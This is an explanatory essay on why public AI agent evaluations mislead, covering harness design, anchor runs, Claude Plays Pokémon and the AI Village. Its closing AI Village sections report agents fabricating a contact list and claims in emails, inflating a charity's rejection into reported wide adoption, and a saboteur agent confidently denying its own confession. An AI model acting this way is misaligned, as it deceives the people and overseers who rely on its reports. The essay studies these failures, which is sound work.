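# Public evaluations of AI agents: late results and scores from different harnesses

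## What a harness does and why a public result can mislead

An AI agent uses a language model to take actions, such as pressing buttons, running commands or clicking through web pages. It receives the result of each action and acts again, often for thousands of turns. The model is the trained network, which receives text or images and returns text or tool calls (structured requests such as "press A"). The agent's other part is the harness, or scaffold, the software that determines what the model receives, which tools it can use, what information is saved for later and when a run stops. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* gives the usual shorthand, "agent = model + harness".

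Many people now judge new models by watching agents work in public. A streamed evaluation is a long agent run that its operators broadcast live, usually with a single run per model. In February 2025, Anthropic reported on one of its Claude models playing the Game Boy game Pokémon Red, and a live stream followed. The AI Village, where several agents work on open-ended tasks in public view, is another example. A rolling leaderboard is a table of scores on a set of tasks that its maintainers update as new models appear. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out through a computer's command line, has a prominent leaderboard.

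People watch the streams partly for fun. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, a forum post of May 2026, mentions a thousand viewers late on a Friday night and suggests nostalgia and the 2025 race between AI companies as reasons. But people also use the streams as evidence. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) uses Claude's run to score its author's earlier forecast that an AI would play a game like Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. The forecast required that the harness give no more help than the one on the Claude stream. David Hershey, who built that stream at Anthropic, admitted in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he did not know how useful it would be as an internal benchmark.

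The word "harness" has an older meaning that still causes confusion. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) traces it to software testing, where a test harness is the scripts and infrastructure that run the tests. Machine learning adopted that sense in the term "evaluation harness", a program that runs a model through standard tasks and records how well it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes this from the agent harness, which lets a model act. So a claim that two models "used the same harness" may mean only that the same program graded them.

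### One turn of the loop

Suppose an agent is playing Pokémon Red and its character is in a cave. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, a blog post that analyzed the first version of the Claude stream, describes what happens next.

On each turn, the harness first builds the context, which is everything the model will receive. On that stream, the context held the tool definitions, a fixed set of instructions, Claude's long-term notes, a summary of earlier play and the recent history. With each screenshot, the harness also included facts it had read from the game's memory, such as the character's coordinates, each Pokémon's health and which tiles were walkable. These extras matter more than one might expect. *Running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and o3 on Pokémon Red*, a hobbyist's write-up of the three models playing the opening of the game, reports that without a line of text naming the current location,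 the models would make one up and carry on from there.

Then the harness calls the model, which returns some reasoning and a tool call. The model keeps nothing after the call, so on the next turn it has access to earlier steps only if the harness puts them back into the context.

Next, the harness executes the action. Claude could send a list of button presses, or it could give a navigation tool the coordinates of a tile on the screen, such as (6, 21). The tool then found the shortest route using the game's map data and pressed the buttons. A viewer sees the character walk around a corner either way, but in the second case ordinary pathfinding code chose the route.

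The harness also manages memory. A long game produces far more text than a model can take in at once, so the harness has to discard some of it. When the history on the Claude stream passed a set length, Claude wrote a summary, the harness cleared the history, and a second model call checked the long-term notes for mistakes. The harness that *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes for Google's models replaced the history with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. The content of the notes also depends on the model. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, one set of Pokémon notes records that Weedle, a caterpillar, is poisonous. After the same number of steps, Opus 4.6 had ten files sorted into directories, including one of lessons from its own failures.

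Finally, the harness checks whether to stop. In the starter version of *Claude Plays Pokemon*, David Hershey set a default limit of ten steps, which is enough to see that the code works but not much more. Benchmarks usually have several stopping rules. In the tests in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026), an episode ends when the agent finishes the task, uses up its step budget or replies without a tool call. A livestreamed run can continue until the agent wins or the operator stops it.

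A step is one turn of the loop, with one call to the model for an action. Step counts are hard to compare because a step may contain one button press or twenty, and because the definition of a step can vary. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* counts each tool call as a step on most of its benchmarks, but on one it follows the benchmark's designers and counts the turns of the agent, the simulated user and the tools. On the Claude stream, Opus 4.7 could queue longer sequences of presses than earlier models, and one commenter under the May 2026 post suspected that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 even though it took fewer steps.

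### The same loop as a formula

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, a study of agents on medical tasks, define a harness $h$ as three procedures, $h = (C_h, U_h, T_h)$. Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$: the history, the files, the game itself and whatever budget remains. As long as the stopping procedure $T_h(s_t)$ returns 0, the loop runs again for a model $m$ working on a task $x$. The harness first turns the state into a context:

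$$c_t = C_h(s_t)$$

The model then produces an action $a_t$, where $\pi_m(c_t)$ stands for its probabilities of giving each possible response to that context:

$$a_t \sim \pi_m(c_t)$$

Last, the harness executes the action, collects the observation $o_t$ and updates the state:

$$(o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U_h(s_t, a_t, x)$$

$U_h$ therefore covers both the button presses and the memory. An agent is the pair $(m, h)$. Only the middle of the three expressions contains the model, and even there the harness determines the model's context.

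The same agent can do well on one run and badly on the next, so careful testers run it several times and average the scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, write the resulting score as $B(M, H)$, the benchmark score of model $M$ under harness $H$. A streamed evaluation normally supplies one random draw from the distribution of possible scores.

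When Wang and colleagues swap harnesses, they hold fixed the exact model version, the software that serves it, the context window, the time limit and the tasks. Prompts, tool formats, retry rules and sampling settings count as part of the harness. On that reading, the "effort" setting that some providers offer is also part of the harness. It changes how much computation a model spends on an answer but not the model's name.

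Zhang and colleagues accept that, for someone choosing a product, the score of the whole agent is the only one worth having, because nobody uses a model without a harness. That argument doesn't hold for someone who reads the score as a fact about the model, as most people do when they see a headline that one model has beaten another.

### Fifteen points with no owner

Suppose an old model in an old harness scored 55 last year, and a new model in a new harness scores 70 this year.

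| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 55 | ? |
| **New model** | ? | 70 |

The two known scores don't show how much of the 15-point gain comes from the new model. All of it does if the old model would also score 55 in the new harness, and none of it does if the old model would score 70. The old model might even score 74 there, in which case the new model is worse in that harness and the improvement in the software hides the decline.

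Now suppose somebody runs the old model in the new harness and it scores 65. Of the 15-point gain, 10 points come from the harness (65 − 55) and 5 from the model (70 − 65). This rerun of an older model is an anchor run, because it ties the old results to the new ones.

Filling the other empty cell instead would also split the gain, but perhaps differently. Suppose the new model scores 57 in the old harness. The model then contributes 2 points (57 − 55) and the harness 13 (70 − 57). Both splits are correct. The new model leads the old one by 5 points in the new harness and by 2 in the old. The difference of 3 points is the interaction, the extent to which a harness helps one model more than another. One extra cell is therefore enough to divide the gain, but it takes all four to find out whether the two splits differ. Zhang and colleagues treat the full two-by-two grid, with the tasks and stopping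 rules held constant, as the smallest valid design. Each cell also has to be an average over enough runs, since a gap of 3 points between single runs could easily be luck.

The size of the interaction between model and harness varies in practice. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found harness effects that changed direction from model to model, while in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) three models kept the same order across three harness settings.

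Filling a cell is also harder than the table suggests, because whether two harnesses are the same can be a matter of degree. The hobbyist who compared three models at Pokémon wanted to test them under identical conditions but could not quite do so. Gemini did not consistently take in the screenshot unless the game text was joined into one string. The o3 model often missed information that arrived as a tool result, so the text and the image had to go into a separate message. These changes kept the original format from putting two of the models at a disadvantage, but they meant that each of the three models ran in a slightly different harness.

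### Late, mismatched or misnamed

A public result can mislead in three ways, and it helps to keep them apart because each needs a different repair.

The result may be late. $B(M, H)$ can be accurate, but $M$ may no longer be the model people are asking about, or the run may have progressed since someone described it. One analysis of Claude Opus 4.5 playing Pokémon came out two weeks after the model's release, when the run was at 48,000 steps and Claude was stuck in an office building. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* appeared two months later, at 230,000 steps, and reported that Claude had left the building, won all eight badges and got stuck somewhere else. Its author apologised for the short post, explaining that it had to be out before the next Claude made it obsolete.

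The harnesses may differ, as in the invented example, even when the results are only a day old. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the Pokémon runs of Claude, Gemini and GPT and concluded that different games, harnesses and criteria had made meaningful comparison impossible. Reports gave Claude's progress in actions, Gemini's in hours and GPT-5's in steps. Leaderboards have the same problem. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a reader who compares two entries "is comparing two systems, not two models".

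The model behind the name may also have changed. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at a different snapshot, so two tests under one alias, a month apart, may have reached two different networks. If they did, the comparison fails even when the harness is identical, because the same label refers to two different models $M$. The model can also change during a run. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) now links to a notice about "fallbacks" in its later model Claude Fable 5, where the system switches to a less capable model after a query about biology. An agent that triggers a fallback gets some of its answers from a model that the report of its score may not name.

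### Long runs and frequent releases

Agents are slow to test when the task is long. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* estimated in early 2025 that Claude took about 40 hours to perform 10,000 actions, so the 35,000 actions it needed to earn its first three badges took roughly 140 hours. An average human finishes the whole game in 26 hours. Opus 4.5 was still playing after more than two months.

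New models arrive in clusters. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, noted that Opus 4.5 came out within a week of new flagship models from both OpenAI and Google. When a company replaces a model partway through a run, the operator can let the run continue and get a result for the old model, or reset the game for the new model and leave the old one with a last known position but no finishing time. Slow runs are the most likely to end unfinished like this. The operator of the Claude stream reset it when Opus 4.6 appeared.

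A new model release is also a natural time to improve the harness. Hershey added two tools for Opus 4.7, so the model and the harness changed together, and there were no results for an older model with the new tools or for Opus 4.7 without them. Readers of the May 2026 post asked how an older Claude would do in the newer harness. The reply was that nobody knew, and that Pokémon takes too long and costs too much to be a rigorous benchmark. The hobbyist paid about $30 per 2,000 steps in 2025. At that rate, one run of 230,000 steps would cost about $3,450.

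Runs have since become much shorter. According to a comment in the thread *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in just over 50 hours with a harness that supplied only the screen. At that speed, an operator could finish a run within days of a release and still have time for an anchor run, as long as the provider keeps the older model available and that model doesn't get stuck for months.

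## Claude Plays Pokémon: one game, successive models, a changing harness

Claude Plays Pokémon used the same game for fifteen months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's first public attempt in February 2025 to Opus 4.7's win in May 2026. Readers need results from a series of models on one task to judge progress. But Hershey changed the harness along the way, and chance strongly affected how far each run got.

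The project began as a side interest around the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and Hershey returned to it with each major model, Engadget reports. According to The Information, he wanted to see how Claude performed on a long task by itself. To finish Pokémon Red, a player has to beat eight gym leaders, who each award a badge, then cross a cave called Victory Road and defeat the Elite Four and a champion. In the chart Anthropic published in February 2025, Claude 3.0 Sonnet never leaves the starting house, and 3.7 Sonnet earns three badges.

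### Nine months at three badges

The stream started the next day. Futurism credited Claude 3.7 with three badges in its report of the launch, the same number as in Anthropic's chart, but the public attempts went much less smoothly. In one, Claude took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, an early cave, and later got stuck because it never spoke to Bill, a character the player has to meet. In the next, it spent 69 hours around the same cave. At one point it let all its Pokémon faint on purpose, which sends the player back to a Pokémon Center. It then wrongly concluded that it had got through Mt. Moon and deleted its notes on the cave.

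By April 2025 this run had reached about 215,000 actions. According to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, a forum post from that month, the run's last notable gain was an item that lights up dark caves, which came at about 118,000. The run ended with three badges, the same three that Anthropic's own run, shown in the chart, had earned in 35,000 actions. The stream therefore showed how long the model could go without earning a fourth.

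Hershey relaunched the stream for the new Claude 4 models in May 2025, live during a talk called *Claude Plays Pokemon*. Anthropic mentioned in its launch announcement that Opus 4 had written itself a "Navigation Guide" while playing, but did not say how far the model got. According to *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue*, Hershey told a reporter who asked that Opus 4 had earned three badges, no more than its predecessor. In the public run, Opus 4 still had not earned a fourth badge after 380 hours and 54,000 actions.

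Sonnet 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 got no further in the story either, but they reached the usual sticking points faster. Badge counts showed no progress between February and November 2025, although the models were getting better at the parts of the game they could already do.

### Where the steps went

Opus 4.5, which Willison wrote about on 24 November 2025, finally got past three badges. A small tree that the player has to cut down blocks the entrance to the fourth gym, and Claude spent about four days and 8,000 steps circling the building looking for another way in. It gave up, cleared a different dungeon, came back more than 13,000 steps later and found the tree almost at once.

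That was still the quick part of the run. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* gives the step counts for the main obstacles that followed, and the follow-up post of early 2026 put the total at 230,000, with Claude in Victory Road:

| Part of the game | Steps taken by Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Start of the game to Silph Co. | about 29,000 |
| Silph Co., an office building | just over 50,000 |
| Safari Zone | about 8,000 |
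| Cinnabar Mansion | 112,000 |
| Everything else, including Victory Road so far | about 31,000 (the remainder) |

Two buildings account for about 70% of the run. In one of them, Silph Co., the player needs a Card Key that lies on the floor in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 kept treating items on the floor as worthless. The harness marked the spot with a small text label, but the model rarely noticed it, and when it did, it often mistook the key for an irrelevant character. Weeks later, it passed the key again and picked it up for no obvious reason. If it had picked up the key on its first trip, the run would have been perhaps a fifth shorter with the same model and harness.

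The Cinnabar Mansion has switches that open some barriers and close others. Claude could not work out which switch did what, and it recorded its mistakes in its notes, which misled it again later. It got through the Safari Zone fairly easily by searching methodically and keeping good notes, although viewers had expected that area to be the main obstacle.

Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, while Opus 4.5 needed around 200,000 or more. Anthropic also reports that Opus 4.6 had three badges after 14,000 steps; at the same step count, Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town. A gap this wide is hard to attribute to luck alone. But Opus 4.6 then got stuck too, and stayed in Victory Road for months. To cross it, the player pushes boulders onto switches in the floor, and Claude did not recognise the switches. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every tile it could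 reach, which would not work for the larger puzzles that followed.

### Resets and out-of-date reports

Opus 4.5 had been in Victory Road for two weeks when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Hershey restarted the game. According to the May 2026 post, nobody really complained, because Opus 4.5 looked hopelessly stuck. But it had also looked hopelessly stuck in Silph Co. and the mansion, and had got out of both. No one knows whether it would have finished the game, and an interrupted run like this needs its own statistical treatment.

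Written accounts of the stream went out of date even faster than the runs. When the December 2025 analysis was written, at 48,000 steps, Opus 4.5 had spent only about 19,000 of the more than 50,000 steps it would spend in Silph Co. Opus 4.6 soon made the follow-up out of date too, as its author had expected.

The follow-up rechecked the earlier claims one by one, and most still held. Claude still had better vision than its predecessors, used its notes better and escaped from loops sooner, and it still planned poorly over long stretches. The planning claim needed some softening, though. On its first visit to the Safari Zone, Claude had left behind the Gold Teeth, an item that the player trades for the ability to push boulders. Much later it worked out what it was missing and went straight back, following its own notes. The description of the model's behavior therefore held up reasonably well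 for as long as that model was playing, although the report of its position in the game was out of date within days.

A restart can make a model appear to go backwards. In April 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* reported that Claude was past its third badge. TechRadar's *I'm a massive Pokemon fan and now I'm obsessed with AI models*, published on the 29th, then placed it at Mt. Moon, which comes earlier in the game. Both were right, because Hershey had reset the game in between. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was playing both before and after the reset.

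### The harness changelog

Many viewers trusted this stream more than its rivals because its harness gave the model relatively little help. Hershey said he had deliberately not tried to "hyper engineer" it. Still, the harness did more than Anthropic's first announcement suggested. The announcement described it in one sentence, as basic memory, screen pixels as input, and functions for pressing buttons and moving around. Besides the game-memory data and the automatic summaries, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* lists written advice on how to play, labels drawn over the screenshot, and "Critic Claude", the second copy of the model, which also tried to help the first when it got stuck.

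Hershey then kept changing the harness. He published a partial changelog, and viewers and commenters have described further changes. They sometimes say only that an earlier version was different, so the table gives the model by which each change had been made, though some may have been made earlier.

| Model | Change to the harness | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | One memory file, created by the harness, replaces the many that 3.7 Sonnet could create | Helps; the old setup usually hurt 3.7 Sonnet |
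| Opus 4.5 | The navigation tool can cross water and use the side entrances of gates | Helps in the later game |
| Opus 4.5 | The navigation tool avoids tiles that spin or teleport the player, and the next screenshot waits until a spin is over | Helps in mazes |
| Opus 4.5 | Several tailored prompts removed | Hinders |
| By Opus 4.7 | Critic Claude, hints about the visuals and some general advice removed | Hinders |
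| By Opus 4.7 | Earlier limits on memory files and button presses relaxed | Faster, with more room for error |
| Opus 4.7 | A tool to zoom in on part of the screen, and a tool to store screenshots | Helps |
| Opus 4.7 | Several presses of the A button allowed in one step during dialogs and menus | Fewer steps |

Some of these changes make the game easier and others make it harder, so it isn't clear whether the final harness made the game easier overall than the first did. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* makes this point in its comments, in reply to a reader who felt that changing the harness defeated the purpose.

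The Team Rocket Hideout, a maze full of arrow tiles that spin the player across the room, was one of the two obstacles that had stopped every earlier Claude. Opus 4.5 was the first to clear it, but it was also the first to play with a navigation tool that steered around those tiles. Even with this tool, Opus 4.5 lost about 9,000 steps in the maze because it kept overlooking a pair of arrows. According to the changelog, the old tool could move the character onto a spinning tile in a way the model had no chance of noticing, so the tool may have caused some of the earlier failures. A run of Sonnet 4.5 with the new tool would show how many, but nobody has published one.

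Anthropic says that harnesses "encode assumptions about what Claude can't do on its own", and that these assumptions go stale as models improve. This is a reasonable argument for changing the harness with each model. In another of its agents, Anthropic had added a routine that cleared the context, because Sonnet 4.5 would wrap up its work too early as it neared the context limit. Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the routine was no longer useful. A harness frozen in February 2025 could have held later models back in a similar way. But each improvement to the harness also makes the results a little harder to compare with last year's.

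### Why the step counts stopped being comparable

In spring 2025, Engadget described a step on the stream as a paragraph of reasoning followed by a single button press. A model that can send several presses per step will take fewer steps even if it plays no better.

In a hypothetical comparison, one model takes 30,000 steps with an average of two button presses each, for 60,000 presses. Another takes 15,000 steps with an average of five, for 75,000 presses. A chart of steps would show the second model as twice as fast, even though it pressed more buttons to reach the same point. Converting steps to presses requires each run's average number of presses per step. The commenter who suspected this effect in Opus 4.7's results did not give those averages.

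Counting presses instead of steps would not fully fix the comparison, because the change also affected what the model could remember. Victory Road is full of random battles, and running from one takes several presses. When each press was a separate step, it added text to the context and pushed out the history of the puzzle Claude was trying to solve. With several presses in a step, a battle takes up less of the context. One viewer thought this mattered more to the win than the zoom tool did.

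Older models might not have gained as much. As another commenter pointed out, Hershey presumably allowed longer sequences because Opus 4.7 could handle them, and an earlier model might have made more mistakes per step with them. That would be an interaction between model and harness, as in the two-by-two grid, and nobody has measured it.

Steps per obstacle are also a problematic measure for Opus 4.7, which often left a dungeon when it ran into difficulty, carried out tasks elsewhere and returned later. The game allows many of its milestones in any order, so a chart that shows steady progress from one to the next has to assign the steps spent on those detours to one milestone or another. One detour was partly due to the harness. Opus 4.7 left the dark Rock Tunnel to get the ability to light it, as a sensible human player would. But the harness already marked the tunnel's walkable tiles, so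 the trip gained nothing.

### What the win supports

Opus 4.7 finished the game in 325 hours. It lost to the final opponents a couple of times, then bought healing items and won. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon*, written after close observation of several of these runs, does not call the result a breakthrough. It argues that Opus 4.7 is somewhat smarter than Opus 4.6 and that, although its run was not better in every respect, it had the one improvement that was still missing.

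That improvement was in vision. Opus 4.7 recognised the switches in Victory Road without the zoom tool, which Hershey had very probably added because earlier models missed the switches. The tool therefore can't explain this change, so the observation partly substitutes for a controlled test. The same isn't true of the whole game, since in the Team Rocket Hideout, Opus 4.7 could tell which way the arrows pointed only after zooming in.

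The screenshot tool is harder to rule out. A commenter who had followed Opus 4.6 disputed that the model couldn't see the switches. According to the commenter, it often noticed an odd-looking tile but dismissed it as an item or decoration. It once wrote down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with the next puzzles until Claude deleted it while tidying its memory. If that is right, Opus 4.6 needed a lasting record of what a switch looks like at least as much as it needed better eyesight, and a store of screenshots provides such a record. During one of the puzzles, Opus 4.7 had a switch in both its stored screenshots and its notes, but it still took nearly a day to start pushing the boulder consistently in the right direction. The post expresses doubt that the tool was decisive, which may well be right, but one run isn't enough evidence to tell.

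Opus 4.7 was also lucky not to have the move Dig, which takes the player straight out of a cave. Claude often had a Pokémon with Dig in earlier runs. Using it in Victory Road also resets the boulder puzzles, and viewers had seen Claude lose long stretches of work that way. When Opus 4.7 found the item that teaches Dig, its party was full and none of its Pokémon could learn the move. It later tossed the item to make room in its bag. One commenter called Dig "kryptonite" for previous Claudes. Another thought it would only have delayed Opus 4.7, because the model's notes were good enough for it to solve the same puzzles again, which it did more than once.

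Finishing the game is also a rather crude measure. A model that recognises the switches can win, while one that is nearly as good but doesn't recognise them stays in the same cave for months. The badge count hid real gains in 2025, and the win in May 2026 made a moderate gain look large. People who had followed the details were not very surprised. According to a commenter who took part, forecasters on Metaculus had since February mostly expected a win in May or June. The models' memorised knowledge of the game makes the result even harder to interpret.

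The win therefore shows only that Opus 4.7, in the harness of spring 2026, could finish Pokémon Red at least once. Better vision was probably an important reason. It is unclear how much of the advance over Opus 4.6 came from the harness, because no older model is known to have played in the final version. Finding out might not require a full rerun. If Hershey kept Opus 4.6's last saved game and its notes, he could load them into the new harness and see whether the model gets through Victory Road, the one obstacle that separated the two models.

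A proper benchmark would need many more runs. In April 2025, *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* put the minimum at ten full playthroughs, because so much depended on chance, such as which way Claude happened to wander in Mt. Moon. Ten playthroughs would take perhaps a year, "at which point there'd be new models". Anthropic released at least six more models in the following year. An operator could shorten the wait by running the games side by side, but would still have to pay for all ten. Played one after another, ten games would take about 19 weeks at Opus 4.7's speed and three weeks at the speed of Claude Fable's later run through FireRed.

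## The AI Village: models join and leave while the tasks change

The operator of the Claude stream changed the model and the harness but kept the same game. In the AI Village, the task changes too, usually every week. AI Digest, a charity that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village as a live stream since April 2025. The agents share a group chat and work on open-ended goals such as raising money, organising an event or selling T-shirts.

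### Computers, notes and weekly goals

Each agent has its own Linux computer with internet access, a Google account and a GitHub account, and it can install any software. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes a loop much like the one on the Pokémon stream, except that the model clicks, types, runs commands or posts in the chat instead of pressing game buttons.

An agent's memory consists of notes that it writes for itself. Every 40 actions, the harness encourages the agent to write down anything worth keeping, and a new session then starts with those notes in the prompt. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. They carry over from one goal to the next, so an omission can last for months. Agents can query the Village's history, but they first have to notice that something is missing. Binksmith mentions agents that drop their Twitter account from their notes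 and never tweet again.

Staff set a goal with a chat message, usually on a Monday, and send perhaps one to four more messages during the week. Some goals last much longer than a week. From July to early November 2026, each agent had its own goal, such as gaining Substack subscribers or making a profit from a merchandise store.

The Village opened with four agents running for two hours each weekday. In *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich, an outside observer, reported 27 agents running for eight hours, which raised the daily total from 8 agent-hours to 216. By late November 2026, AI Digest's page on Claude Opus 5 listed 38 agents.

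### Arrivals and departures

New models join the Village soon after release. The table compares release dates from Willison, Neuron Makers' *The Frontier* (2026) and Brevix's *AI / LLM Intelligence Briefing* (2026) with joining dates from AI Digest's timeline and its pages for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Fable 5.

| Model | Released | Joined the Village | Days between |
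|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 18 August 2025 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 0 |

Evidence about a model can arrive late even if the model joins the Village early. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release, and the agent was silent for weeks because of export controls, according to its AI Digest page. The write-ups also come later than the runs. AI Village's archive dates its review of 2025 to 2 February 2026, three days before Anthropic released Opus 4.6.

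In the first two months, AI Digest often swapped a model for a stronger one. GPT-4o lasted 13 days and o4-mini one day. Later agents have tended to stay. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the original four, remained until February 2026. AI Village's review of 2025 explains two of the removals. OpenAI's o3 had spread false information to the other agents for months. xAI's Grok 4 could not work out the harness's function calls and left after ten weeks. It might have done much better in a harness with a different tool format, so its poor record is weak evidence about the model's ability.

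### Is it one harness?

Binksmith says the harness is "pretty much the same" for every agent, but there are exceptions. Gemini agents get two extra rules, to look up an element's coordinates before clicking on it and never to make two tool calls in one response. DeepSeek-V3.2 can't process images, so it works through the command line, with a special script for Gmail.

AI Digest also ran a second copy of Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, the staff noticed no major difference between the two copies. This is the closest the Village has come to a controlled test of its harness, since the model and the period were the same. But the staff relied on their impressions, and each copy built up its own memory. A very large harness effect is therefore unlikely for Opus 4.5, but this may not hold for other models.

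The harness has also changed over time. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, a release of the Village's logs, includes a dated list of changes to the prompts, tools, memory system and roster. AI Digest asks researchers to read this list before drawing conclusions about behaviour over time. The code is not public, so researchers have to rely on the list instead. *Emergence World* (2026), which covers another platform for long runs with many agents, provides its full prompts and environment configuration. Repeating its study still depends on providers keeping the same models available. Where they have retired a snapshot, *Emergence World* names the closest available successor.

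### The same week, in different company

The fairest comparisons in the Village are between agents that had the same goal in the same week. In one chess tournament in late 2025, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits and 3.7 Sonnet made 8. Both agents also had the same working hours and mostly the same harness, so these figures are reasonable evidence that Opus 4.5 worked faster. They don't show how well it played or how good the exhibits were.

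The two agents still had different memories, because Opus 4.5 had just arrived while 3.7 Sonnet had months of notes. It is unclear how much such notes matter, but AI Village has one worrying example. During a merchandise contest in summer 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro kept misclicking and recorded the failures in its notes as software errors. Those notes then led it to treat the next misclick as another software error. A fresh copy might have avoided this pattern, but the Village normally runs only one copy of each model.

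Other agents can also lower or raise a score. While the group was organising an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents accepted that it existed, and the search for it wasted more than eight hours. But in a contest to complete as many games as possible, agents announced which games they were beating, others switched to those games, and the copiers got higher totals than they would have alone. When AI Village repeated the contest without the shared chat to check this, the agents stuck with whichever game they found first.

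A new model release alone can change which agents work together. AI Digest usually splits the chat into two rooms, #best for the most capable model from each leading developer and #rest for the others. Gemini 3.1 Pro has worked in both.

### Two fundraisers, a year apart

*More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, May 2026) compares two charity campaigns and reports that the newer models raised about a quarter as much as the older ones.

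| | Spring 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Charity | Helen Keller International and Malaria Consortium | Doctors Without Borders |
| Agents | Four at a time, seven models in all | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro; Opus 4.7 and Kimi K2.6 joined late |
| Human viewers in the chat | Yes | No |
| Messages to strangers | No approval system yet | Only with staff approval |
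| Raised | $1,984 | $510 |

The 2025 agents had to choose a charity and raise as much money as they could. According to AI Digest's *Collaboratively choose a charity and raise as much money as you can*, the campaign ran for 66 hours over 38 days. Newer models replaced three of the four starting models during the campaign, so even the 2025 total was not raised by a fixed team. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model to stay throughout, raised most of the money.

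Viewers both helped and hindered the agents. Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafting a thank-you email to a donor at an address it had made up, until a human pointed out the mistake. Other visitors got agents to play Wordle, watch cat videos or plan a trip to Warsaw.

For 2026, AI Digest wanted to run the latest models for a similar number of hours, this time without human help. The agents tried to beat the previous year's fundraising total, which they had misread as $232. By the time a staff member corrected them on 14 April, they had raised $300 and had been celebrating. They then produced a 29-page campaign site, two videos and two games, according to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*.

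Tekofsky attributes the lower total mainly to a smaller audience. Viewers had been the main source of donations in 2025, and fewer people followed the second campaign. They could no longer talk to the agents, and a fundraiser run by AI was less of a novelty. The donation figures make this explanation plausible. Seventeen people gave $510, an average of $30 each. At that rate, 49 more donors would have matched the 2025 total. A popular post by any model could bring in that many.

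The audience was probably not the only factor, though, because the agents partly chose it. They had spent the previous week interacting with agents outside the Village, and then aimed most of their promotion at other AIs. Kozobarich adds that they put more effort into proving the campaign was genuine than into reaching potential donors. Both are weaknesses, although the focus on other AIs may be due more to the previous week's goal than to the models. The staff's rules also limited the agents. One of them, gemini-3-1-pro, wrote in the post *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* (2026) that the campaign was under a strict ban on unsolicited outreach to humans.

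The two totals can't show how much each of these factors mattered, or whether the 2025 models were better fundraisers. Tekofsky rejects that idea, and the quality of the later work supports her. A campaign by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2026, under the new rules and with the smaller audience, would have served as an anchor run and shown roughly how much the change in conditions reduced donations. But AI Digest had retired the model weeks earlier. Several older agents were still in the Village, but they spent the campaign playing a role-playing game in #rest.

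The merchandise stores pose the same problem. Claude Opus 4 won the 2025 contest with a profit of $126 in about three weeks, or $44 a week. Fable 5 made a larger total profit, about $360 between July and early November 2026, but that was $21 a week, and it sold mostly to people it had corresponded with. Opus 4 was competing against other agents' stores and had human visitors in the chat for at least part of the contest. AI Digest's accounts differ on when the chat closed. It closed midway through the contest according to the review of 2025, and in August according to Binksmith.

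### Behaviour that no fixed test looks for

The Village is more useful for discovering what agents do than for ranking them. A benchmark designer has to decide in advance what to measure, and few would have thought to test whether agents report a charity's rejection as approval. The Village's agents did this while trying to reduce global poverty. They built a tool for checking eligibility for benefits and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite and probably automated rejection. Kozobarich traces how the agents recorded the reply as a sign of approval, then exaggerated it from message to message until they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries.

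In another case, the agents built a game while secretly assigned saboteurs tried to slip references to eggs into its code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was a saboteur, then denied it. Another agent produced the timestamped logs, but the denial was so confident that others began to doubt them. The agent that had first spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information. A test of a single model could not have produced this failure, because it depended on agents influencing one another.

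Discoveries like these lead AI Digest to change the harness. After Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most with made-up claims, the staff told the agents not to send unsolicited messages to humans, and later added the approval tool. These precautions were sensible, but they probably reduced how much the 2026 fundraiser could raise.

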